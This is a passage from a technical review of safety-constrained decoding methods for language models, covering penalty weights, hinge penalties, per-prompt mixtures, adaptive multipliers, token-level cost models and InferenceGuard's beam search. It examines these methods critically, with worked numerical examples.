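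The measured average met every limit that the base model could meet. The weight $\lambda$ grew tenfold as the limit tightened from −4.25 to −4.50, because the limit was then close to the lowest average the method could reach. Someone tuning $\lambda$ by hand in small steps could easily stop long before reaching 17.

Chittepu and colleagues then compared methods on 1,024 test prompts, using separate models to judge helpfulness and harmlessness. Among the methods that left the base model unchanged, best-of-20 with a weight of 0.6 balanced the two best. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, which fine-tunes a model on preference data, and about as harmless. Raising the weight to 2.0 reduced helpfulness and made responses only slightly safer. Safe RLHF, which trains the model using a reward model and a cost model, did best overall.

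The effect of the weight almost disappeared when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Its ratings for best-of-20 were similar at weights of 0, 0.6 and above. Chittepu and colleagues point out that its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the two specialised models, so it may have been rating overall quality twice, which would explain the similar ratings. The evidence for calibration therefore comes mainly from learned reward and cost models, the same kind of scorer that the method optimises.

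Chittepu and colleagues' expected-cost guarantee applies to methods that work with complete responses, such as best-of-N. They describe the same weight as a heuristic when a decoder uses it token by token. Exact next-token probabilities would require a sum over every possible ending, which is too large to compute. In the experiments, ARGS with the calibrated score was less helpful than the fine-tuned model without steering, and the method of Mudgal and colleagues did best among the token-by-token methods.

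Even best-of-N matches the theory only approximately. The formula for $\pi_\lambda$ describes a random draw in which better responses are more likely, while best-of-N always returns the top scorer among its samples. Chittepu and colleagues advise using at least as many candidates as there were responses per prompt in calibration, because with fewer candidates the calibrated weight would be too strong. They also prove that the estimated weight approaches the correct one as the numbers of prompts and responses grow, but the proof assumes that the calibration prompts resemble users' prompts.

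The limit still applies only to an average. In the three-response example, suppose the base model produces A, B and C equally often and $\beta = 1$. A limit of 1.5 gives a weight of about 4.57, and $\pi_\lambda$ returns C, the response over the budget, 67 per cent of the time. Likewise, the average of −4.131 in the Llama experiment does not determine how many responses were harmful.

A calibrated weight suits an operator who is responsible for total harm across many conversations and can accept more risk where it brings the most benefit. Small errors in the cost model also matter less with a weight than with a budget. Under a budget of 10, a response with a cost of 9.9 passes and one with 10.1 fails, even though the cost model may not reliably distinguish them. A weighted score penalizes them almost equally. An operator can also use a budget and a weight together. Once the budget has removed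 C from the three responses, any weight below 4.5 selects A.

### Penalising only the excess

Another option is to charge nothing for safety cost within the limit and a fixed rate for anything above it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses such a hinge penalty to train a model's weights. Its objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda \max\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - d,\; 0\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The penalty rate $\lambda$ stays fixed throughout, so training does not have to adjust it as Safe RLHF does.

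Applying a hinge to each response separately would solve the three-response example. C exceeds the budget by 0.5, so its score is $14 - 0.5\lambda$, while A and B keep their full rewards. A scores highest when $\lambda$ is above 12. But *Certifiable Safe RLHF* applies the hinge to the average cost. The mixture of B and C has an average cost of exactly 1.5, so it receives no penalty and scores higher than A.

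A hinge on each response also differs from InferenceGuard's violation penalty $n$, because the hinge grows with the excess while $n$ is fixed. With the hinge, a response with a reward of 8.1 and a cost of 1.505 would score higher than A unless $\lambda$ were above 20. The violation penalty only has to be larger than the difference in reward.

The paper's main theorem states that a policy trained to the optimum earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit, and that its average cost exceeds $d$ by at most $\epsilon$ if $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$. The best policy within the limit has no penalty, so a policy that exceeds the limit can beat it only if the extra reward is larger than $\lambda$ times the excess. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the extra reward is at most $R_{\max}$ and the bound follows. However, the theorem allows rewards from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$,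 so the extra reward can reach $2R_{\max}$, and $\lambda$ has to be twice as large to give the same bound.

In practice, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a moderate $\lambda$ chosen by experiment, and its training algorithm does not use $R_{\max}$. The theorem therefore gives no specific limit on the trained model's average cost or on the cost of individual responses.

Human evaluators compared the trained model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. They found its response less harmful in 677 cases and more harmful in 455. On helpfulness it won 602 comparisons and lost 503, a win rate of about 54 per cent, although the abstract gives both win rates as about 60 per cent. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get around a model's safety training, the new model gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22. The cost model used to train the new model classified these responses,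 so the counts are probably biased in the new model's favour. The new model differed from Safe RLHF in its cost model and its penalty, and these comparisons don't show how much each difference contributed.

### Choosing a mixture for each prompt

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, a paper at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, set a limit for each prompt and need no access to the model's internals. Their method starts from a fixed set of finished responses and a stock refusal. It measures each response's extra helpfulness $M_i$ and extra risk $\Delta_i$ relative to the refusal, and then finds the best probabilities $p_i$ with which to return them:

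$$\max_{p}\; \sum_i p_i M_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i \Delta_i \le T.$$

The objective and the limit are both weighted sums, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The method then draws one response according to these probabilities. If the solver fails, the method returns the refusal.

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh call $T$ a hard cap, but it limits only the average cost over the mixture. Given the three responses above, a refusal with zero reward and zero cost, and $T = 1.5$, the program returns B with probability 25 per cent and C with probability 75 per cent. C has a cost of 2, so three draws in four exceed the cap. For deployments that need repeatable output, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh suggest returning the most probable response instead of drawing one at random. Here that is always C, so the average cost also exceeds the cap.

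Another problem is that, in the basic version, averaging the risk scores understates the risk of a mixture of responses. The model judges its own candidates, and the score is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether a response is harmful. If two equally likely responses have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of about 0.02, while the actual average is about 0.25.

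Nguyen and Tran-Thanh have evidence that strict limits can be wasteful. They compared the linear program with a filter that discards every response above a risk threshold and returns the most helpful one left, which amounts to a separate budget check on each response. Both methods used the same risk scores from Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier. On 440 unsafe instructions with 16 ready-made responses each, the linear program chose a response that humans had labelled safe for 419 instructions, compared with 338 for the filter at its best threshold. The additional safe choices were responses to which the classifier had assigned a probability of harm between 0.1 and 0.5.

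This is a fair warning about applying a strict limit to uncertain scores. But a response labelled safe on this benchmark is a refusal, so the result provides little evidence about recovering useful answers. The candidates were also fixed in advance, whereas a decoder can generate more if too few are acceptable. When Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tested ordinary instructions with uniformly low-risk candidates, the linear program, the threshold filter and best-of-N performed similarly.

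The quality of the scores mattered at least as much as the selection rule. When LLaMA-2-7B scored the candidates, the linear program chose a response that carried out the harmful request in 5.1 per cent of cases, compared with 27.2 per cent for the best competing method. With the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the rate was 41.5 per cent, compared with 22.0 per cent for the best competitor. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh prove that if every risk score is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, lowering the cap by $2\varepsilon$ keeps the true average risk within the original limit. The factor of two covers one error in the candidate's score and one in the refusal's. However, the operator has to know $\varepsilon$, which may be so large for a poorly calibrated scorer that only the refusal qualifies.

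### Multipliers that change as violations accumulate

A fixed weight does not depend on earlier safety costs, but a weight that changes during operation can. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) makes the Lagrange multiplier part of the state. The multiplier increases when the agent falls short of a requirement and decreases when the agent exceeds it. The policy takes the current multiplier as an input, much as a policy in Sauté RL takes the remaining budget.

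Their motivating example is a task that no fixed weights can solve. An agent moves among three areas and must pass through the central one to get from one side area to the other. It must spend at least a third of its time in each side area and as much of the rest as it can in the centre, where it cannot stay two steps in a row. Choosing each allowed move with probability one half solves the task. But if the designer gives the central area a reward of 1 and each side area a fixed weight, the best policy either spends half its time in the centre or stays in one side area forever. When both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same reward, including those that fail the task.

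With changing multipliers, the weight on a neglected area grows until the agent goes there, and then shrinks. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues first train a policy that can act on any combination of weights, then keep updating the weights while the agent operates. In their example, none of the individual policies meets the requirements, but switching between them does. The time average in the side area they tracked was exactly one third. In a larger simulation with four areas, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement.

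For a safety cost, the corresponding update is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(c_k - b)\big),$$

where $c_k$ is the cost in period $k$, $b$ is the allowed average per period, and $\eta$ sets how quickly the multiplier reacts. Applied to repeated choices among responses A, B and C with $b = 1.5$, the multiplier would hover around 5.25. Each C would raise it by $0.5\eta$ and each B would lower it by $1.5\eta$, so the decoder would settle into three Cs for every B. This is the same mixture as before, spread out over time.

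The multiplier differs from a remaining budget even when both track the same response. For example, four blocks with costs of 3, 4, 0 and 5 and a budget of 10 have an allowance of 2.5 per block. The table uses $\eta = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$ and ignores any effect on which blocks are chosen.

| Block | Safety cost | Remaining budget $z$ | Multiplier $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 10 | 0 |
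| 1 | 3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | −2 | 2.5 |

Before the fourth block, the remaining budget is 3, so a decoder using $z$ would penalise a block with a cost of 5. The multiplier is 0, so a decoder using $\lambda$ would give safety no weight. One harmless block has cancelled the effect of the first two on the multiplier. A smaller $\eta$ would not help, because it shrinks every value in the last column by the same factor and zero stays zero.

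The remaining budget can rule out a block before the decoder accepts it, however high its reward. The multiplier only sets a penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh, and it rises only after violations have exceeded the limit.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, with probability one, their method meets its requirements on average over an infinitely long run. This is different from an almost-sure constraint on each response, and a response of a few blocks ends long before such an average becomes meaningful. The proof assumes that some policy meets every requirement by a positive margin, that rewards are bounded, and that each period gives an unbiased estimate of the current policy's performance. The reward can fall short of the optimum by up to $\eta B^2/2$, where $B$ bounds how far the reward at any step can be from the requirement. A smaller $\eta$ improves the long-run result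 but makes the multiplier slower to respond.

Later work has extended the idea to teams of agents. *Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (2024) trains policies for the whole range of multipliers in advance and updates the multipliers during deployment. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) shows that constraint violations shrink as the multipliers change in smaller steps and as the agents exchange information more often.

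For a language model, it would be more natural to update the multiplier after each response and carry it over to the next. A service that answers thousands of prompts an hour could then hold its average safety cost near a target even as the mix of prompts changed. But the adjustment after a harmful response would not help the user who received it. A long run of harmless prompts would also lower the multiplier, so the penalty would be weaker for the next harmful request.

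## Measuring safety cost on unfinished text

Budgets, fixed penalties and multipliers all depend on a safety cost for each piece of text, so errors in that cost affect all three. InferenceGuard uses a cost model from Safe RLHF that was built to judge complete responses, but decoding requires scores for text that stops mid-sentence.

### How the cost model learns

For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) hired crowdworkers to judge answers in two stages. The workers first labelled each answer safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise. They then compared two answers to the same prompt and chose the more harmful one and, separately, the more helpful one.

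The cost model $C$ learns from the labels and the comparisons together. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful answer and $y_l$ the less harmful one, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(y_l)\big).$$

The function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability, and the label $s$ is $+1$ for an unsafe answer and $-1$ for a safe one. The first term is small when the more harmful answer has the higher score. The other two terms are small when unsafe answers score above zero and safe answers score below zero.

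Suppose an unsafe answer scores 2 and a safe one scores −1. The three terms add up to about 0.49. Raising both scores by 2 leaves the first term unchanged, because the difference is still 3, but the total rises to 1.38 because the safe answer now has a positive score. The labels therefore give zero a meaning that it would not have with comparisons alone. Dai and colleagues describe zero as the score of an imaginary response on the border between safe and unsafe. In their model, a response that scores 2 has an 88 per cent chance of being more harmful than the border case, and one that scores −2 has a 12 per cent chance.

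The first cost model put 95.62 per cent of complete test responses on the correct side of zero. Accuracy fell to about 85 per cent in the next two rounds, when the data also included prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. A unified model for all three rounds classified 85.83 per cent of responses correctly and ranked 70.44 per cent of pairs correctly. Some of the ranking errors may come from the data, since the crowdworkers' agreement rate on safety was only 66.53 per cent.

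*Certifiable Safe RLHF* attributes some errors to the comparisons between answers. When both answers are harmless, the model must still give one of them a higher cost. In addition, $k$ answers to a prompt produce $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels. The paper shows two safe responses that the Safe RLHF model scored at 0.80 and 0.70, where scores above zero mean unsafe. However, scores of −1 and −3 would satisfy both the comparison and the labels, so the comparison does not force either score above zero. The formula also includes two label terms for every comparison, which weakens the claim that the comparisons outweigh the labels.

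*Certifiable Safe RLHF* trains its cost model on labels alone. Dai and colleagues had tried something similar, using a safety classifier's raw scores as the cost, and found it much less effective at making the trained model harmless. Decoding with a budget may have different requirements, because it depends on how far a response is from a limit as well as which of two responses is worse.

### Token costs, running totals and final scores

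The cost model processes text from left to right and produces a score at every token. PKU-Alignment, which released the model, shows this on the model card with a short greeting. Each score depends on all the text up to that point, so the score at the word "isolating" in a harmful answer applies to the whole prefix ending there, and the word itself may contribute very little to it.

Training uses only the score for the complete response, so the scores at earlier positions are a by-product. This is common for reward models too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that they often compute their score from the end-of-sequence token.

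In the February 2025 version of InferenceGuard, Ji and colleagues refer to a "token-wise cost model" from Safe RLHF. Their appendix links to the Safe RLHF code and credits the model to *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a dataset paper that trains its cost model on the same kinds of labels and comparisons as Safe RLHF does. Ji and colleagues give no formula for converting the scores at each position into the cost $c_t$ that the violation state subtracts. The simplest reading is that $c_t$ is the score at position $t$, which would mean the decoder adds up the scores of successive prefixes.

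A made-up answer about cleaning products shows why the difference matters. In the table, each phrase is one step, and the prompt alone has a score of 1.

| Text added | Score of the prefix | Running total of scores | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some websites recommend mixing bleach with ammonia | 4 | 4 | +3 |
| to make a stronger cleaner. | 5 | 9 | +1 |
| Never do this, | 1 | 10 | −4 |
| because the mixture releases toxic gas. | −3 | 7 | −4 |

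The finished response scores −3, which is safe. But the running total of prefix scores reaches 10 at "Never do this", so InferenceGuard with a budget of 10 would penalise the response just as the warning begins. The total counts the same dangerous phrase again at every later step until the score falls.

A decoder could instead use the change in score as the safety cost. The changes in the table add up to −4, the final score minus the prompt's score, because the intermediate scores cancel as they do in potential-based shaping. This method counts each rise once and prevents a harmful prompt from using up the budget of a harmless answer. However, the changes are often negative, and the theory behind the violation state does not allow negative costs.

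The published results also appear to mix final scores with running totals. In the February 2025 version, unsteered Alpaca-7B has an average cost of 1.33, yet about 70.5 per cent of its responses exceed the budget of 10. If both figures came from the same totals, the over-budget responses would add more than 7 to the average, and the others would have to average below −19. More likely, the average uses the scores of finished responses and the safety rate uses running totals. In Dai and colleagues' plot, the scores of Alpaca-7B's finished responses fall almost evenly on both sides of zero, which supports this reading.

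The two measures can also rank methods differently. On Alpaca-7B, a version of ARGS steered by the cost model had an average cost of −2.21, and 81.6 per cent of its responses stayed within budget. InferenceGuard without the critic had a worse average of −0.63 but kept 88.14 per cent within budget.

### Negative costs can repay harm

Ji and colleagues rely on non-negative costs in both their theory and their February 2025 algorithm, since they state in the appendix that $z$ "only decreases" over time. Yet they also report there an average cost of −2.89 for unsteered Beaver-7B-v3. The cost model is working as intended, because Dai and colleagues trained it to give harmless text negative scores. The February 2025 version does not describe clipping these scores at zero, shifting them or otherwise correcting them.

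If the decoder subtracts negative costs unchanged, harmless text adds to the budget. For example, with a budget of 10 and no discounting, a harmful passage with a total cost of 14 lowers the state to −4. Five harmless tokens at −2.9 each then raise it to 10.5, which is more than the response started with. Discarding every prefix with a negative state would prevent this, but if all of InferenceGuard's candidates fail after the last retry, it continues with some of them anyway.

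Even strict rejection would not help if the harmless text came first. Twenty tokens at −2.9 would raise the state from 10 to 68, and a harmful passage with a total cost of 60 would then lower it to 8. The state stays positive throughout, and the total cost of 2 satisfies the constraint as written. But the constraint no longer does what the operator wanted, because the harmless introduction offsets the cost of the harmful passage. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* found the same kind of compensation between separate responses, and negative token costs would allow it within a single response.

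Clipping fixes this by replacing each cost with $\max(0, C)$. The harmless introduction then leaves the state at 10, and the harmful passage takes it to −50.

Two other ways of making the scores positive can use up the budget on harmless text. The first adds a constant that raises the lowest score to zero. In PKU-Alignment's greeting example, the first three scores, all for tokens in the prompt, are about −9.44, −2.52 and −2.66. Adding 9.44 would turn the second and third into costs of 6.92 and 6.78, so two harmless tokens would exceed a budget of 10. The second converts each score into a probability with $\sigma$. A score of −2.89 becomes a cost of about 0.053, so a harmless response whose tokens all had that score would use up a budget of 10 after about 190 tokens.

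### Why a prefix is harder to judge

Scoring unfinished text can penalise a quotation before its rebuttal, as in the bleach example. Refusals can cause the same problem. An answer that begins "You are asking how to launch a cyberattack on a bank" contains the harmful request but no refusal yet. Scoring can also miss harm that comes later. The Alpaca-7B response warns against making people feel bad and then explains how to do it. A low score after the first sentence would be correct for the text so far but would not predict the harm in the second.

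Training a cost model only on complete responses does not directly constrain how it scores unfinished ones. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained on comparisons of full responses may assign arbitrary scores to partial ones. The training loss contains only the scores of full responses, so adding 5 to the score of every unfinished prefix would leave the loss unchanged. The same reasoning applies to the Safe RLHF cost model, whose labels also concern complete responses.

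The theorem shows that training permits such errors, but not how large they are in practice. A network uses the same weights at every position, so its scores for partial text are unlikely to be pure noise. ARGS also raised the reward of finished responses by using partial scores from this kind of model, which would have been difficult if those scores were uninformative.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the errors matter for a safety budget. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers judged 2.45 per cent of Beaver-7B-v3's responses harmful, while Ji and colleagues, in the February 2025 version, found about 24 per cent of the same model's responses over the budget of 10. The figures are not directly comparable, because the prompts were different and random sampling may have produced more harmful answers in the second test. Still, the gap is about tenfold, and one would expect a large gap if harmful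 prompts gave the first part of a refusal positive scores, pushing the running total over the budget before the refusal was clear. Human labels for the over-budget responses would show how many were actually harmful.

Tan (2026), in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, addresses a related problem, in which certain tokens trigger over-confident refusals. Tan's system, SEAT, smooths its risk signal over the whole sequence. It did better than eight other methods at resisting jailbreaks on four benchmarks and at answering well on two neutral datasets. Because the comparison was between whole systems, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from smoothing, but it does suggest that a decoder can be made safer without increasing over-refusal.

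### What should a partial score measure?

One remedy is to train the scoring model on prefixes, but each prefix then needs a label. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* points out that people find it hard to compare unfinished text and that most preference datasets contain no such comparisons, so it gives each prefix the label of the full response it came from. Applied to safety, this method would label the warning at the start of the Alpaca-7B answer as harmful because the next sentence is harmful.

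That label is useful for predicting where a response is going, but it is the wrong measure of the harm already written. A violation state records the safety cost accumulated so far, so it needs a score that measures existing harm. InferenceGuard uses its critic to predict how the response will end. If the decoder subtracted predictions from the budget at every step, it would repeatedly deduct for harm that might never occur.

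*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes a different target, the score of the best full response that could follow the prefix. The training method alternates between ordinary comparisons of full responses and a rule for prefixes,

$$r(y_{1:i}) = \max_v\, r(y_{1:i} \oplus v),$$

which sets the score of each prefix equal to the highest score that any next token $v$ can give it. Repeating the rule until the response ends gives the score of the best ending.

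For a safety cost, the corresponding target is the lowest cost that any ending could have. Suppose that 90 per cent of a prefix's likely endings have a cost of 8 and the rest have a cost of 0, so the average is 7.2 and the lowest is 0. The average is the better guide if the decoder samples one ending, because that ending will probably be harmful. If the decoder samples 128 independent endings, at least one is almost certain to be harmless, so the lowest cost is more useful, provided that the decoder can recognise the harmless ending. Neither target measures the harm already present in the text.

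The University of Waterloo thesis *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment* likewise concludes that stable reward-guided decoding needs reward models carefully designed for individual tokens. Some safety monitors, including the small probes in *Stop Early, Spend Less* (2026), are already designed to score every token.

### How small errors use up the budget

Small, consistent errors add up in a running total. At a false cost of 0.1 per token, harmless text uses up a budget of 10 after 100 tokens, or after 106 with the discount of 0.999 in the February 2025 version. Both lengths are below the 128-token maximum in those experiments. At a false cost of 0.70 per token, the lower of the two scores that *Certifiable Safe RLHF* criticised, the budget would run out by the fifteenth token.

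Underestimating harm is just as serious an error. If the cost model scores harmful text 0.1 too low at every token, a 100-token response can exceed the harm budget by 10 units. The decoder also searches for text with a low predicted cost, so it tends to select responses whose harm the model underestimates.

Clipping can create a consistent error even when the original errors average zero. Suppose harmless text has a true cost of 0, and the model's scores vary around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25. Clipping sets negative scores to zero and keeps positive ones, so the average cost becomes about 0.1 per token, enough to use up the budget in 100 tokens. If harmless text scores around −2 or −3, clipping causes much less error because few scores are wrong by enough to rise above zero.

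A threshold above zero gives more protection against false costs. The decoder can add $\max(0, C - \tau)$ to the running total, so scores up to $\tau$ add nothing. With $\tau = 0.5$, the false cost of 0.1 is ignored, but so is a real cost of 0.4 per token, which would add up to 40 over 100 tokens. Too high a threshold therefore prevents the running total from capturing small costs that accumulate.

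An operator has to choose the threshold and the budget together, and can use responses that human reviewers have accepted or rejected as a guide. This works only if the operator adds up the costs of all prefixes exactly as the decoder would and checks that harmless responses pass at every length the service allows. Measuring the error on single tokens is not enough, because neighbouring prefixes are almost identical and probably have similar errors. If the error on each token has a standard deviation of 0.25 and there is no clipping, the error in a 100-token total has a standard deviation of 2.5 when the errors are independent and 25 when they are identical.

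Scoring once per 32-token block instead of once per token reduces the accumulation of false costs, but it reduces the cost of real harm by the same factor. In a 128-token response, a false cost of 0.1 per score adds up to 0.4 instead of 12.8. If the second half of the response scores 3 throughout, the total for that half falls from 192 to 6, so the harmful response now stays within the budget of 10. Dividing the budget by 32 would catch it, but the false costs would then exceed the budget again.

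Scoring at the ends of sentences is the more useful change. It avoids judging many half-finished clauses, though it would still penalise the bleach example after its first sentence. When the score rises sharply, the decoder could add the next sentence to the block, so that the cost model scores the quotation together with any rebuttal before a penalty is applied. But the decoder would have to hold back the text until it had checked the longer block.

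Another option is to count only increases in the prefix score above its previous maximum, starting from zero. In the bleach example, the costs would be 4, 1, 0 and 0. Costs are never negative, and their total is the highest score so far, so a constant false score of 0.1 adds only 0.1 however long the response is. Gradual harm can still count, because the cost model scores the whole prefix and its score can rise as the advice gets worse. But the budget then limits the worst prefix score, so a budget of 10 would probably be far too high, and one false alarm would stay in the total until the response ended.

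## Searching for continuations that stay within the budget

With a safety cost for each token, the decoder can reject text, but it still has to find something better to put in its place. InferenceGuard looks for it with a beam search in which every beam has its own violation state $z$. Ji and colleagues describe the procedure in the February 2025 version, which is the source of all the settings below. The decoder samples $N = 128$ blocks at a time, keeps the best $K = N/4 = 32$, and stops at a maximum length of $D = 128$ tokens. Each block has 32 tokens, so a full-length response takes four passes through these steps:

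1. Sample 128 blocks from the base model. In the first pass they all continue the prompt. Later they continue the 32 surviving beams, which gives each beam four new blocks if the decoder shares them out evenly.
2. Update $z$ for each block, starting from its beam's current value.
3. Score each extended beam. A beam with budget left gets a score based on the task, and a beam with none left gets the violation penalty $n$.
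4. If all 128 beams got the penalty, sample again while suppressing tokens that the failed blocks contained. The limit of $M = 2$ rounds allows one such retry per pass.
5. Keep the 32 best beams and start the next pass, or return the best response if the beams are complete.

Without retries, the decoder samples 4 × 128 × 32 = 16,384 tokens to produce a response of at most 128. A retry in every pass would double that.

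The printed pseudocode doesn't quite match this description. Its scores are costs, with a large $n$ for a violation, yet it keeps the beams with the highest scores and treats a positive score as a success. A program that followed it literally would keep violating blocks over safe ones. Ji and colleagues presumably meant the negative of the score, but even then a safe block with a task reward below zero would count as a failure. Comparing each score with $n$ avoids this. The pseudocode also runs $D/K$ passes, but $D$ divided by the block length makes more sense. Both equal 4 when $N = 128$. For $N = 512$, which Ji and colleagues also list, $K$ is 128 and the printed loop would stop after one block.

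### Three ways to score a block

The simplest scoring rule runs the reward model and the cost model directly on the unfinished text. If $L$ is the block length, a beam that has just grown from $t$ to $t+L$ tokens scores

$$E_{\text{inter}} = \begin{cases} \gamma^T c_{\text{task}} & \text{if } z_{t+L} > 0, \\ n & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Lower is better. The factor $\gamma^T$ discounts the task cost to the end of the response. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and $T = 128$ it is about 0.88 for every beam, so it doesn't change the ranking.

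The constrained decision process applies the task cost only at the end-of-sequence token. If the search did the same, all unfinished beams with budget left would tie at zero. It instead scores the unfinished text with the reward model, so it has to estimate both helpfulness and safety from prefixes.

The rule checks $z$ only at the end of a block, which catches any overspending inside the block as long as costs are never negative.

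Some cost models can only judge complete responses. For these, Ji and colleagues train a critic with two outputs. The output $f^1$ is the predicted probability that the response will end within budget, and $f^2$ is its predicted final task cost, including the discount. The score becomes

$$E_{\text{critic}} = \begin{cases} \gamma^T c_{\text{task}} & \text{if the response is complete and } z_T > 0, \\ n & \text{if the response is complete and } z_T \le 0, \\ f^2 & \text{if it is unfinished and } f^1 > 0.5, \\ n & \text{if it is unfinished and } f^1 \le 0.5. \end{cases}$$

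The decoder evaluates a complete response by its actual costs. For an unfinished response, it predicts the chance of ending within budget and applies the full violation penalty if that chance is 0.5 or less, even if nothing harmful has appeared yet.

The critic also takes $z$ as an input, which is odd in this setting. If the safety cost arrives only with the complete response, the decoder has nothing to subtract from $z$ before then. With a budget of 10, dividing by 0.999 at each token would raise $z$ to about 10.3 after 32 tokens, whatever the text contained. The critic would then have to estimate safety from the base model's activations alone.

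When scores for unfinished text are available as well, the decoder can combine them with the critic. Complete responses get the same score as before, and an unfinished beam gets

$$E_{\text{mix}} = \begin{cases} \gamma^T c_{\text{task}} + \eta f^2 & \text{if } f^1 > 0.5 \text{ and } z_{t+L} > 0, \\ n & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The weight $\eta$ sets how much the predicted final task cost counts relative to the current task cost. To pass, a beam must also have budget left, so the critic's safety output can only remove additional beams here. The February 2025 version reports one set of results "with Critic" but doesn't specify which of the two critic rules produced them or what value of $\eta$ was used.

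### One small search

Suppose the decoder samples only four blocks per pass and keeps two. The budget is 10, and there is no discounting. After the first pass, the models return these made-up values:

| Block | Task cost so far | Safety cost | $z$ after the block | $f^1$ | $f^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | 2 | 8 | 0.7 | −7 |
| B | −7 | 9 | 1 | 0.2 | −9 |
| C | −9 | 12 | −2 | 0.05 | −10 |
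| D | −3 | 0 | 10 | 0.9 | −6 |

With $\eta = 1$, the three rules give these scores:

| Block | Direct queries | Critic only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | −7 | −12 |
| B | −7 | $n$ | $n$ |
| C | $n$ | $n$ | $n$ |
| D | −3 | −6 | −9 |

All the rules discard C, although it is the most helpful block. With direct queries, the decoder keeps B and A, because B still has 1 left in its budget. Both critic rules keep A and D.

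In the second pass with direct queries, the decoder samples two blocks after A and two after B. A's continuations have safety costs of 3 and 9, which leave budgets of 5 and −1. B's have safety costs of 2 and 4, which leave −1 and −3. Only A with its first continuation has budget left, and it goes on to the next pass. One of the failed beams goes on too, because the decoder always keeps two beams.

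If the decoder had kept only one beam ($K = N/4$ with four blocks), it would have kept B. Four continuations of B with costs of 2, 3, 4 and 6 would all have failed, and the decoder would have had to retry.

In a full-size search, the failed beams that fill the remaining places could waste a lot of computation. If only 5 of 128 beams have budget left, the decoder keeps 27 failed ones as well. With four new blocks per beam, 108 of the next 128 samples continue text that is already over budget. The decoder could instead drop the failed beams and divide all 128 samples among the other five, about 25 each.

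### How the critic learns to predict the ending

As a language model reads text, each layer stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which the model uses to retrieve information about that token when it processes later ones. The decoder caches these vectors to avoid recomputing them. The critic takes the cache, the base model's last hidden state (the vector used to compute next-token scores) and $z$ as inputs, so it never has to process the text from scratch. Downscaling and attention layers compress these inputs. The critic has about 0.7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as the base models.

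Ji and colleagues trained it on responses from the base model itself, five for each prompt in the training set of PKU-SafeRLHF. They scored each complete response and gave all its prefixes the same two labels, namely whether the response ended within budget and what its discounted task cost was. Training minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ \text{BCE}\big(f^1_t,\; \mathbb{1}[z_T > 0]\big) + \big(f^2_t - \gamma^T c_{\text{task}}\big)^2 \Big],$$

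where BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. If three of the five responses to a prompt end within budget, the prediction with the lowest loss at the start is 0.6. Once the five responses diverge, each longer prefix has only one outcome, and the critic has to generalise from similar prefixes.

The alternative was temporal-difference learning, which trains each prediction towards the prediction one step later. Ji and colleagues argue that it would combine safety and task quality into a single number that depends on $n$. Block A in the example has a 0.7 chance of ending within budget and an expected task cost of −7. With $n = 100$, a critic with one output would learn to predict $0.7 \times (-7) + 0.3 \times 100 = 25.1$. With $n = 1{,}000$, the right prediction would be 295.1, so the critic would have to be retrained. The separate predictions, 0.7 and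 −7, hold for any $n$. A temporal-difference critic could also have two outputs, so this is really an argument for predicting safety and task quality separately.

In practice, changing $n$ makes almost no difference to InferenceGuard. The scoring rules assign $n$ either in full or not at all, without multiplying it by a probability, so every $n$ above the worst possible task cost gives the same ranking.

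The threshold of 0.5 also departs from the objective the critic is supposed to approximate. If the penalty is 1,000, the expected reshaped cost is 295.1 for A and $0.9 \times (-6) + 0.1 \times 1{,}000 = 94.6$ for D, so D is much better. But both pass the threshold, and the critic-only rule treats all probabilities above 0.5 alike, so it ranks A first because A's predicted task cost is lower.

The rule can be too strict with candidates below the threshold, because the critic learns how the unsteered base model tends to finish, while InferenceGuard keeps choosing among candidates. B has only a 0.2 chance of ending within budget, but with four independent endings, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59 per cent. The rule could often be too strict on a base model without safety training. About 29 per cent of Alpaca-7B's unsteered responses met the budget, so a well-calibrated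 critic would initially predict about 0.29 on average, and many first blocks would be penalized before any harm had appeared. A lower threshold early in the response, or a ranking that used $f^1$ as well as $f^2$, would keep more of these blocks.

### What happens when every block fails

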